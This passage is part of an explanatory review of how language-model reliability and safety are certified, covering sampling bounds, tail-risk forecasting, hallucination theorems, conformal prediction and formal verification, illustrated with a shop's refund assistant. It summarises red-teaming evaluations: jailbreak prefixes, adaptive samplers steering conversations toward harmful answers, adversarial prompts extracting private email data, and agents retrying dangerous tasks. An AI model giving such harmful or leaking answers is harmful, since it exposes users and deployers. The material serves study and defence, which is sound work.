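All of these models are now old, but the comparison is still useful. Mistral-7B had a perfect score without prefixes but did worst with mixed jailbreaks, which an ordinary benchmark would have missed.

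The good results are weaker than they look. Fifty samples with no biased responses give an interval of 93% to 100% for the rate of unbiased responses, so even the best possible certificate allows bias in up to 7% of cases. The detector for these prompts agreed with human judgement only 76% of the time, and it counted refusals as unbiased. Chaudhary and colleagues also describe their specifications as average-case, since an attacker could search for a prefix that works better than a random one.

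Other certifiers use different distributions. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, bounded the probability that a model correctly answers questions about information in its prompt. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* draws its prompts from knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities linked by facts. A question might require the model to combine two links, such as a person's birthplace and the country it is in, while ignoring distracting text. *Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, an early version of this work, tested Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models and found that comprehension improved with model size.

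*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) certifies bounds on the probability of a harmful response across a whole conversation. Its system, C3LLM, links harmful questions that have similar meanings, and each path through the resulting network is a conversation. A conversation fails if any response in it is harmful. In a more dangerous setting, the sampler adapts its path to steer the conversation towards a harmful answer. For the worst model, the paper reports a certified lower bound of 70%, which means that, with high confidence, at least 70% of the conversations in one distribution contain a harmful response.

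Each of these projects needed its own code, and small mistakes in the sampling can invalidate the statistics. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for such specifications. A Lumos program describes scenarios as a graph, independently draws random parts of the graph, and turns them into prompts with templates or image tools. The language can express the earlier specifications for bias, comprehension and conversations. It also works with BEAVER, which verifies a model's behaviour on one prompt at a time without sampling.

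Lumos found that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave unsafe or incorrect driving advice at least 90% of the time in scenarios with right turns in the rain. Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts, with 95% confidence. Both figures are lower bounds on the failure rate, which this method is best at establishing. A modest sample can disprove a vendor's claim that a model protects private data, but showing that the model almost never leaks it would take thousands of tests without a leak.

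Chaudhary and colleagues describe black-box statistical certification as "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments". That seems too generous, because the result depends on a distribution someone made up. A vendor could write a program full of easy questions about shoes and get an excellent certificate. Lumos makes this easier to catch, since an auditor can read the program and see what it leaves out.

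### Finding harms that sampling misses

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. If this probability is one in ten million, a tester who samples 1,000 answers will almost certainly see no harmful ones. The Clopper–Pearson interval then runs from zero to about 0.4%, the same interval the tester would get for a model that never gives a harmful answer.

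One method uses the model's token probabilities instead of waiting for a harmful answer to appear in a sample. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. A program searches part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a lower bound that needs no confidence level.

Suppose half of all answers to the customer with the shoes begin "You can return them within", and the model then gives "60" a probability of 0.01. At least 0.5% of answers therefore contain the 60-day error. The search could find this lower bound by reading the probabilities along one path. A tester would need to sample about 600 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

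This works only if an answer that becomes harmful stays harmful no matter what follows. The shop would have to count "60 days" as a violation even if the assistant corrected itself in the next sentence.

The tree is far too large to search completely, so Nazeri and colleagues explore branches that are probable and on which the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful answers. They judge this resemblance by comparing the model's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers. Choosing branches poorly makes the bound less useful but never false. The table shows one of their experiments on Llama 3.2 3B, in which both methods could generate 1,000 tokens. The sampling temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens.

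| Temperature | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 to 3.8% | $3.76\times10^{-19}$ |
| 0.6 | 0 to 4.7% | $7.77\times10^{-8}$ |
| 1.0 | 0 to 5.2% | $4.25\times10^{-7}$ |

A thousand tokens is enough for fewer than 100 answers, so plain sampling was unlikely to find a harmful one. Even a million answers sampled at temperature 1.0 might have included no harmful ones if the true rate was close to the search's bound.

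The search can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe, because unexplored branches may contain more harm. For the same reason, a low bound is little help in deciding which of two models is better. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that the harmful answers they found show the model "cannot be certified for safety". This is true only if the standard is zero harm. A bound of $4\times10^{-7}$ leaves open whether the true rate is above or below a limit of 1 in 10,000. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and it covers one prompt and one oracle, which in most of the experiments was a list of three phrases.

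Importance sampling gives an estimate of the failure rate instead of a one-sided bound. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples from an unsafe version of the model that often gives harmful answers, then corrects for how much more likely those answers are than in the real model. A harmful answer that is 10,000 times as likely in the unsafe version counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. This needs far fewer samples, but the estimate will be too low if the unsafe version rarely gives the kind of harmful answer that the real model gives. The team tested only single questions and models that don't reason before answering.

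### Forecasting rare behaviour

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query answered correctly in the test may still have a 0.1% chance of a wrong answer. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises.

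Suppose the shop tests 1,000 messages. The riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-4}$, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least $10^{-3}$, so the exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by a quarter again with each tenfold increase in rarity, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 will have a probability of at least $10^{-2.25}$, or about 0.0056.

| Riskiest share of messages | Elicitation probability | |
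|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10^{-4}$, or 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-3}$, or 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-2.25}$, or 0.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10^{-1.69}$, or 2% | Forecast |

In general, if $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that the riskiest 1 in $n$ queries reach, the method assumes

$$-\log Q(n)=c\,n^{-\gamma}$$

and estimates the constants $c$ and $\gamma$ from the ten highest values in the test. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample.

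Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the settings they tried for the riskiest single query, predictions were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers.

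The total risk can be high even when each query's risk is low. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a wrong answer, the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 63%.

These forecasts extract more information from a small test than the rule of three can, but they depend on a stronger assumption. Test queries and future queries must come from the same distribution, and the pattern among the ten riskiest queries must continue beyond them. If one message in 50,000 quotes an old voucher code that always makes the assistant invent a term, a test of 1,000 messages will probably include no such message. The method also doesn't yet provide uncertainty estimates, so it gives a useful warning but not a guarantee.

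### When future messages differ from the test

Every bound described so far on the failure rate for future customers assumes that their messages will resemble the tested ones. Conformal prediction, which provides sets of candidate answers with a coverage guarantee, relies on a similar assumption. Attackers violate this assumption most easily because they choose what to send. If one phrase in ten million makes the assistant offer a full refund on anything, ordinary customers will hardly ever type it, but somebody who finds it can use it repeatedly and post it online. Even an attacker with no special skill can keep trying. A message with a 1 in 1,000 chance of working on each attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts.

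Agents that can make several attempts at a long task pose a related problem. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse tests that divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. For an agent that fails all ten tests at each of four milestones, they calculate how many attempts it could make in use while testers can still claim, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. Their formula allows 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

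Both figures are valid only if the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in use than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the test doesn't check it. Holding on average isn't enough, because passing one milestone may be a sign that the agent will pass the next.

Long conversations weaken a bound as well. If every turn has at least a 99% chance of being safe, whatever came before, a 20-turn conversation is guaranteed only about an 82% chance of being safe throughout. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on this bound by grouping similar turns and bounding the transitions between groups. The shop could more simply sample complete conversations and count each one as a single test.

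Customers also change without meaning any harm. If no kind of message becomes more than $r$ times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of $r$. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would become 1 in 1,000 if gift-card questions became ten times as common and nothing else increased by more than that. But this doesn't help with messages the test couldn't have included, such as questions about a product the shop launched last week. If a share $\lambda$ of future messages is of this kind and the old bound $b$ still holds for the rest, the overall failure rate $v$ satisfies only

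$$v\le(1-\lambda)\,b+\lambda$$

With $b$ at 1 in 10,000 and $\lambda$ at 1%, the limit is about 1%, or up to 2,020 wrong answers a year instead of 20. Nearly all of them would come from the new messages. The assistant may well answer those messages correctly, but the old tests can't show that it does.

Repeated testing can invalidate a bound even if the customers stay the same. Suppose a vendor tries 20 versions of the prompt, all with failure rates above 1 in 10,000, and tests each on a separate sample. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%. The usual correction is to divide the permitted error by the number of candidates. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this correction to prompts for models that act as judges. For 20 versions, 5% becomes 0.25%, and each version needs about 60,000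 tests without a failure instead of 30,000. The vendor must also choose the candidates before seeing the test results. If an engineer reads the failures and rewrites the prompt, the new version needs a fresh sample rather than the same messages.

When the premise fails, the certificate is still valid for the version and distribution that the testers sampled. Any failure they found is still real, and a lower bound from the tree search still holds for its prompt. But the shop no longer has an upper bound on the failure rate for its next customers.

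Random sampling can still bound the rate of failures that have already happened. If staff check 600 randomly chosen answers every week, which takes about ten hours, and find no failures in a year, they will have 31,200 clean tests. Provided the number of questions is roughly the same each week, this supports a failure rate of at most about 1 in 10,000 for the year as a whole. The sample would include questions about January's gift cards and the new product, as well as whatever attackers sent, so the shop wouldn't have to assume that these resemble the questions in an earlier test. But it would have this bound only at the end of the year.

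## Guarantees of truthfulness: proven limits and abstention

Testing can show that the assistant rarely invents refund terms only if someone can build an assistant that rarely does. Several theorems prove, under certain premises, that language models must sometimes make false statements, usually called hallucinations. Most of these theorems are no longer an obstacle to building such an assistant if it may decline to answer.

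### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday from what other people ate. A model that never saw such a fact can only guess it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how often a calibrated model gets such facts wrong.

Suppose a model trains on millions of true posts about lunches, and 20% of the posts describe a lunch that no other post mentions. About 20% of future posts will then describe lunches absent from the training data, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model, in the sense used here, reproduces such frequencies, so at least about 20% of its own posts must describe unseen lunches. The model can't tell which unseen lunches happened, and false possibilities vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all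 of its posts about unseen lunches will be false.

In its simplest form, the bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of $n$ training documents:

$$\text{hallucination rate}\ge\text{share seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{\text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

The proof assumes that the training text is entirely true and has at most one such fact per document. It also assumes that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and equally likely to come up. Without this last assumption, the third term grows with the training set, and *Innovation* (2026) notes that the bound becomes vacuous once the set is large enough.

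By the theorem, a calibrated model can't get these facts wrong much less often than the share of them that appear only once in the training data. The theorem doesn't imply that a model must make errors about facts that appear many times, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. Kalai and Vempala warn that it doesn't make hallucination inevitable, since further training can reduce false statements while making calibration worse. They also see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a document in its prompt, because anyone who can check an answer against the document can filter out the mistakes. This applies to the shop, whose policy is in the prompt.

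### Errors left by pretraining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Their main idea is that producing a correct answer is at least as hard as recognising one. Suppose somebody mixes equal numbers of correct answers and random wrong ones, then accepts only those to which the model gives more than a certain probability. If this sorting goes wrong in a share $c$ of cases, the model's own error rate satisfies

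$$\text{error rate}\ge 2c-\frac{V}{E}-\delta$$

Here $V$ is the largest number of valid answers to any question, and $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. $\delta$ measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's answers and the answers in the training text pass the cut-off. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because whenever it isn't zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

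A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers. If 20% of a billion training examples are birthdays that appear only once, a more detailed version of the theorem gives a lower bound on the error rate of about 19% minus $\delta$. With a million examples, the bound falls to about 8%.

The inequality also covers errors caused by a weak model rather than missing facts. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, counts letters reliably. In this case, a better model makes $c$ smaller, which lowers the bound.

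The theorem rules out a calibrated model that is seldom wrong on questions where it can't tell true answers from false ones. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, so the theorem permits it. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining.

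### A theorem from computability

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli reached a more sweeping conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), using the theory of what programs can compute. They number a list of models and a list of all possible inputs. For input 1, they define the correct output as one that differs from model 1's. For input 2, they define it as one that differs from the outputs of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 5 is then wrong on input 5 and on every later input. A program could compute all these correct outputs by running the models.

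The proof counts anything except the one correct output as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It rules out a model that is right on every input no matter which computable function defines the truth. But the proof constructs this truth so that the models on its list get it wrong, while a shop's return period doesn't depend on any model's output. Being wrong on infinitely many inputs also doesn't imply a high error rate, since a model could fail only on messages longer than any customer will ever write.

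### Scoring that rewards guesses

Even if later training can teach a model to abstain, finished models still state falsehoods confidently. Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks score answers. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way. This explanation is plausible, but a survey of benchmarks can't show how much less a model would hallucinate if it were trained under different scoring.

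They propose to state a confidence target $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p>t$. A target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9 points, and a target of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula).

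The shop could set its target the same way. If an invented term costs 812 dollars, as in the Air Canada case, and a correct answer saves 2 dollars of staff time, the penalty is 406 and the assistant should answer only when it is more than 99.75% likely to be right. It is difficult to find a confidence score that is reliable at that level.

A model's confidence in its answer also won't reveal that the question rests on a false premise. For example, a customer might write, "Since shoes have a 60-day return period, where do I send mine?" when the return period is not 60 days. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* treats answering such questions as a separate failure from answering a sound question wrongly. On real questions from Reddit, classifiers trained on five small models' answer confidence detected false premises little better than chance. When asked to point out false assumptions, Llama-3.1-8B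 objected to 74% of the false premises, but also to 57% of the sound questions.

### Conformal prediction step by step

A system that is unsure can also return several candidate answers instead of one. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, sets the number of candidates so that they include the correct answer with a chosen probability, called the coverage. The method requires no assumption about how good the model is.

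Suppose the shop has the model pick one of forty paragraphs from the policy and wants 90% coverage. The permitted miss rate $\alpha$ is then 0.1.

1. An employee takes 99 past questions, the calibration cases, and marks the correct paragraph for each.
2. The software scores each case as one minus the probability the model gave to the correct paragraph. A high score means that the model did badly.
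3. It sorts the $n$ scores and takes the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest as the threshold. With 99 cases, this is the 90th.
4. For a new question, it scores all forty paragraphs the same way and keeps those at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the software keeps every paragraph with a probability of at least 0.15. For a question about discounted shoes, the model might give the paragraph on shoes a probability of 0.62, the one on sale items 0.21 and the one on electronics 0.09. The set then contains the paragraphs on shoes and sale items.

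The guarantee follows from counting. If the new question is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the correct paragraph is in the set. In general,

$$\Pr[\text{correct answer in set}]\ge 1-\alpha$$

Stricter targets require more calibration cases. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the shop would need at least 9,999. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores, so the software has to return all forty paragraphs.

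### What the average hides

The 90% is an average over both questions and random choices of calibration cases. For a particular set of 99 cases, the true coverage is often anywhere from 87% to 93%.

Averaging over questions matters more, because here too an average can hide a group with low coverage. If 90% of questions are about shoes and 10% are about gift cards, coverage of 95% for shoes and 45% for gift cards still averages 90%.

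*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) applies conformal prediction to small text classifiers and describes the usual remedy. The paper calibrates separately for each class, so that the guarantee holds for every class and not just on average. For the shop, each of the forty paragraphs would be a class, and 99 cases for each would mean 3,960 in all. The shop can't calibrate for each individual question, because most messages arrive only once.

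The coverage guarantee also does not limit the share of replies that are wrong. Suppose the assistant replies only when the set contains a single paragraph, which happens for 300 questions in 1,000. The guarantee allows 100 misses per 1,000 questions, and all of them could fall among those 300, so a third of the replies might be wrong.

### Deleting doubtful claims

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to free-form answers, which have no short list of candidates. Their software splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those that score too low.

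Conformal prediction sets the cut-off. For each calibration answer, people mark which claims are false, and the software records the highest score among them, since deleting every claim up to that score would leave only true ones. With 99 answers and $\alpha=0.1$, the 90th smallest of these scores becomes the cut-off. By the same counting argument, on average at least 90% of new answers will contain no false claim after deletion.

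Suppose the cut-off is 0.75 and the refund assistant drafts the following answer.

| Claim | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You can return the shoes | 0.98 | Kept |
| You have 30 days | 0.94 | Kept |
| They must be unworn | 0.71 | Deleted |
| You will get the full price back | 0.66 | Deleted |
| Return postage is free | 0.40 | Deleted |

The customer learns less and may also be misled. Both remaining claims could count as true when checked separately, but without the condition about wear they could lead her to expect too much. If every claim falls below the cut-off, the answer is empty and counts as correct because it contains nothing false.

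Mohri and Hashimoto reported that they could guarantee correctness for 80% to 90% of answers while keeping most of the original text. Guaranteeing 99% usually requires deleting more, and the guarantee sets no minimum for how much text remains. The shop would therefore have to measure separately how often the shortened text still answers the customer's question.

### Certified deferral

The shop would probably rather limit the error rate among the questions the assistant answers and send the rest to an employee. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence is good enough for this. Eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights took two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and gave a confidence from 0 to 100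 with each answer.

For each pair of model and test, Shen used 200 questions to look for a confidence threshold above which the error rate was provably below a limit. The proof used a 95% Clopper–Pearson bound, corrected for the number of thresholds tried. With a limit of 20%, Shen found such a threshold for only three of the 22 pairs.

| Model and test | Answer rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
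| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a 10% limit on errors, no pair received a certificate, partly because the samples were small. A model that answers 200 questions can make at most 12 errors (6%) to be certified at that limit, and fewer after the correction. The best model got about 8% of the ARC questions wrong. A missing certificate doesn't prove that a model is unsafe. Gemma3-12B got 10.8% of the ARC test questions wrong, so it would have met the 20% limit by answering everything, but its results on the 200 calibration questions weren't enough to certify it.

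The confidence scores were also a problem. The median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 for every model on both tests, even for models that were right about a quarter of the time. Shen proved that rescaling such scores can't help to choose which questions to answer if the scores stay in the same order. Rescaling can lower a stated 90 to a more accurate 70, but a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one will still score higher.

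Shen also took the thresholds chosen for a 20% limit on ARC and applied them to TruthfulQA.

| Model | Certified on ARC | Answer rate on TruthfulQA | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | No | 99.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | No | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | No | 14.4% | 50.6% |

All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The two worst had no certificate, but Qwen2.5-7B did, and nearly a third of its answers were wrong. These models are small and dated, so current ones would probably make fewer errors. They would still need a new certificate for each kind of question, and a better model would not change the mathematical bound on what can be concluded from 200 questions.

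### Changed settings

Calibration can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied the sampling temperature and quantization, which stores the model's weights with less precision to save memory. Operators often change these settings to save money or adjust the style of the output.

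Suppose a model scores two paragraphs, and at temperature 1 it gives the wrong one a probability of 0.8 and the correct one 0.2. At temperature 0.5, the software squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so the correct paragraph falls to about 0.06. If the shop calibrated at temperature 1 and keeps paragraphs with at least 0.15, it now discards the correct one. The model still ranks the paragraphs in the same order, but the threshold was set for scores at temperature 1.

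Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models under twelve combinations of settings, with a 90% coverage target. In their main experiment, the models ran at temperature 0.5 with 4-bit weights, and calibration used either the same settings or one of the other eleven combinations.

| Benchmark | Same settings | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
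| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the worst mismatch cut coverage to about half. The effect varied a lot between models and benchmarks, and some mismatches raised coverage, so an operator can't predict it without measuring it.

One repair is to calibrate under every combination of settings the operator might use and apply the highest threshold. This restored the target in nearly all cases, but the sets grew larger. An operator who controls the settings can fix them and calibrate once. The shop may not have that control if a vendor runs the model, so the contract should require notice of any change to the model, temperature or quantization.

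### Adjusting for different questions

When the questions change, the software can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. If gift cards dominate the messages in January, each old question about gift cards might count ten times as much as any other question. But if 10 of the 99 calibration cases are about gift cards, the weighted sample carries only about as much information as 33 equally weighted cases.

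Real messages don't come with labels like "gift card". *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts each question into an embedding and trains a classifier to distinguish old questions from new ones. Old questions get more weight if the classifier rates them as more likely to be new. The method needs a batch of new questions but not their answers.

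Weighted conformal prediction was tested with 16 open models on exam questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction, several models fell short of the 90% coverage target on more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised the median coverage of every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, but it made the prediction sets somewhat larger.

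Weighting has a weaker guarantee than the ordinary method. Lin and colleagues proved that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ minus a gap that depends on how much the scores differ between old and new questions. Nobody can calculate this gap without the correct answers to the new questions, so the shop would not know what coverage it had. Weighting also can't fix a change in the correct answers. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, customers will ask the same questions as before, but the old calibration cases will be wrong.

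### What the refund assistant could promise

The shop could promise that the assistant will answer at least 90% of refund questions and pass the rest to an employee, and that at most 1 in 10,000 of its answers will contain an invented refund term. With 200,000 refund questions a year, answering exactly 90% would mean 180,000 answers, of which up to 18 could contain an invented term. Employees would handle the other 20,000 questions, which would take 1,000 hours at three minutes each.

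To support both parts together with 95% confidence, the shop can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each. It then needs about 37,000 answers without an invented term, so it has to draw roughly 41,000 messages at random. That sample also measures the answer rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. As with versions of the prompt, the shop has to choose the confidence threshold before it draws the sample, or correct for the number of thresholds it tried.

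If the assistant exceeds the error limit, a stricter threshold may help, but only if the assistant's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. With scores as poor as those of most of Shen's models, answering fewer questions would hardly reduce the error rate.

A vendor might promise less, namely that some setting exists at which the assistant meets both figures. The shop can't refute this by showing that one threshold fails, since the vendor can name another. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, analyse a test that rejects the claim only if every permitted rule fails. It needs no correction for the number of rules, because a true claim has at least one rule that works, and the test can wrongly reject the claim only by misjudging that rule. When the shortfall is small and the vendor has many rules to choose from, the number of samples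 needed grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{K(1-\kappa)}{\kappa\,\gamma^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is the promised answer rate, $\gamma$ is how far the vendor falls short, and $K$ is the number of separate confidence ranges a rule may combine. Halving the shortfall quadruples the sample. A high promised answer rate makes the test cheaper, because the vendor has less freedom to choose which questions to skip.

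The shop's own promise holds under these conditions:

- The model version, prompt, temperature, quantization and confidence threshold are the same as in the test.
- The refund policy hasn't changed.
- New messages come from the same mix of customers and topics as the sample.
- The people who judged the sample recognised invented terms when they saw them.

The promise also applies only to customers as a whole. If a tenth of the questions are in Spanish, the assistant could pass half of those to employees and still answer 90% overall, as long as it answered about 94% of the English ones. To promise both figures to Spanish-speaking customers as well, the shop would need a separate sample of about 41,000 Spanish messages, about two years' worth.

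## Formal verification of language models

The shop's promise depends on a sample of about 41,000 messages, and it covers future messages only if they come from the same mix. Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated region, including untested ones. Engineers already use it on computer chips, network protocols and ordinary programs. A verification method is sound if every property it verifies actually holds.

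Researchers who verify neural networks have mostly tried to prove robustness to input changes that shouldn't affect the output. Suppose the shop puts a small network in front of the assistant to recognise refund questions. The shop would like a proof that no typo or synonym can make this network miss one.

### Too many sentences to check

The obvious region is the set of sentences a customer could make by swapping words for synonyms. If a message has 20 words and each has 8 substitutes, every position has 9 choices, including the original word. That gives $9^{20}$ variants, or about $10^{19}$. A computer checking a million of them per second would need about 385,000 years.

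Choosing tests more cleverly doesn't solve this. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound method that sees only inputs and outputs may in the worst case have to try every input, since any input it skips could be one that fails. Most verifiers therefore use the network's weights to rule out failures for many inputs at once.

Verification over a region of inputs works most naturally for images. A pixel is a number, and any small change to the numbers gives another valid image, so "no pixel changes by more than 1%" defines a usable region. Text is harder because no word lies halfway between "shoes" and "boots". Researchers usually convert the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers, and define the region around it.

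### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network's calculation with a range that must contain it, then works out the ranges layer by layer. Suppose the shop's network receives a message as two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has two neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad \text{score}=h_1-h_2$$

It labels the message a refund question if the score is above zero. One such question has $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.3$, so the score is $0.9-0.3=0.6$. The table shows the ranges when each input can change by up to 0.1 or 0.2.

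| | Inputs move by up to 0.1 | Inputs move by up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| $x_2$ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| $h_1$ | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| $h_2$ | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Score, calculated from the ranges | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.3 |
| Score, true range | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.0 |

In the smaller region the score can't fall below 0.2, so a few additions are enough to prove the property for infinitely many inputs. In the larger region the true score also never drops below 0.2, but the calculation allows a score of −0.2, so the result is inconclusive. This happens because the calculation pairs the lowest $h_1$, which needs $x_1=0.4$, with the highest $h_2$, which needs $x_1=0.8$, even though no single input has both.

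This slack grows with every layer. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that interval bound propagation is faster than the alternatives but typically can't certify anything useful about networks with more than about ten layers. Other methods track how neurons depend on each other, which gives tighter ranges but takes longer.

A complete verifier always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time, which it can do by splitting the problem into cases. In the example, the score is exactly $2x_2$ when $x_1\ge x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$ otherwise, and both expressions are positive throughout the larger region. But each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. The method also needs a network built from linear pieces, and the attention layers of a language model don't divide into such pieces because they multiply activations together.

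Casadio and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN, one of the best current verifiers, can handle fairly large image networks, with about 10 million weights. Open language models commonly have 4 to 70 billion weights, 400 to 7,000 times as many.

One could also train a network so that its output can never change much faster than its input. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this method suits language models poorly, because the bounds get looser with each layer and the constraint makes attention less sharp than the models need. The resulting certificates cover only tiny changes to the input.

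### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of network size by changing the system. The software makes many randomly altered copies of a message, has the network classify each one, and takes a majority vote, all without analysing the network's internals. It avoids the worst case for black-box methods because the random alterations limit how much the vote can depend on any one part of the message.

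In a version for text, the software hides most of the words. Suppose each copy of a 20-word message keeps only 4 words, chosen at random, and the network labels 90% of the copies as refund questions. If somebody changes one word, only the copies that kept that word can change their label. These make up 20% of the copies, so at least 70% still vote the same way. If somebody changes two words, the share of copies that kept at least one of them is

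$$1-\binom{18}{4}\bigg/\binom{20}{4}\approx 0.37$$

and at least 53% of the votes are safe. With three changed words, about 51% of the copies are affected and the proof fails. The software has therefore certified the vote against any change to any two words, with no list of synonyms.

The best-known version, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, adds random noise to the input numbers instead. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of the noisy copies get the same label, the vote can't change within a distance of

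$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the distance is about 0.32.

In practice the software estimates the 90% from a sample, so the certificate can be wrong, and Casadio and colleagues give 0.01% as a typical chance of that. The certificate also applies to the vote, not the original network, so the shop would have to run the network many times for every message. Four random words from a customer's question also often don't contain enough information to classify it.

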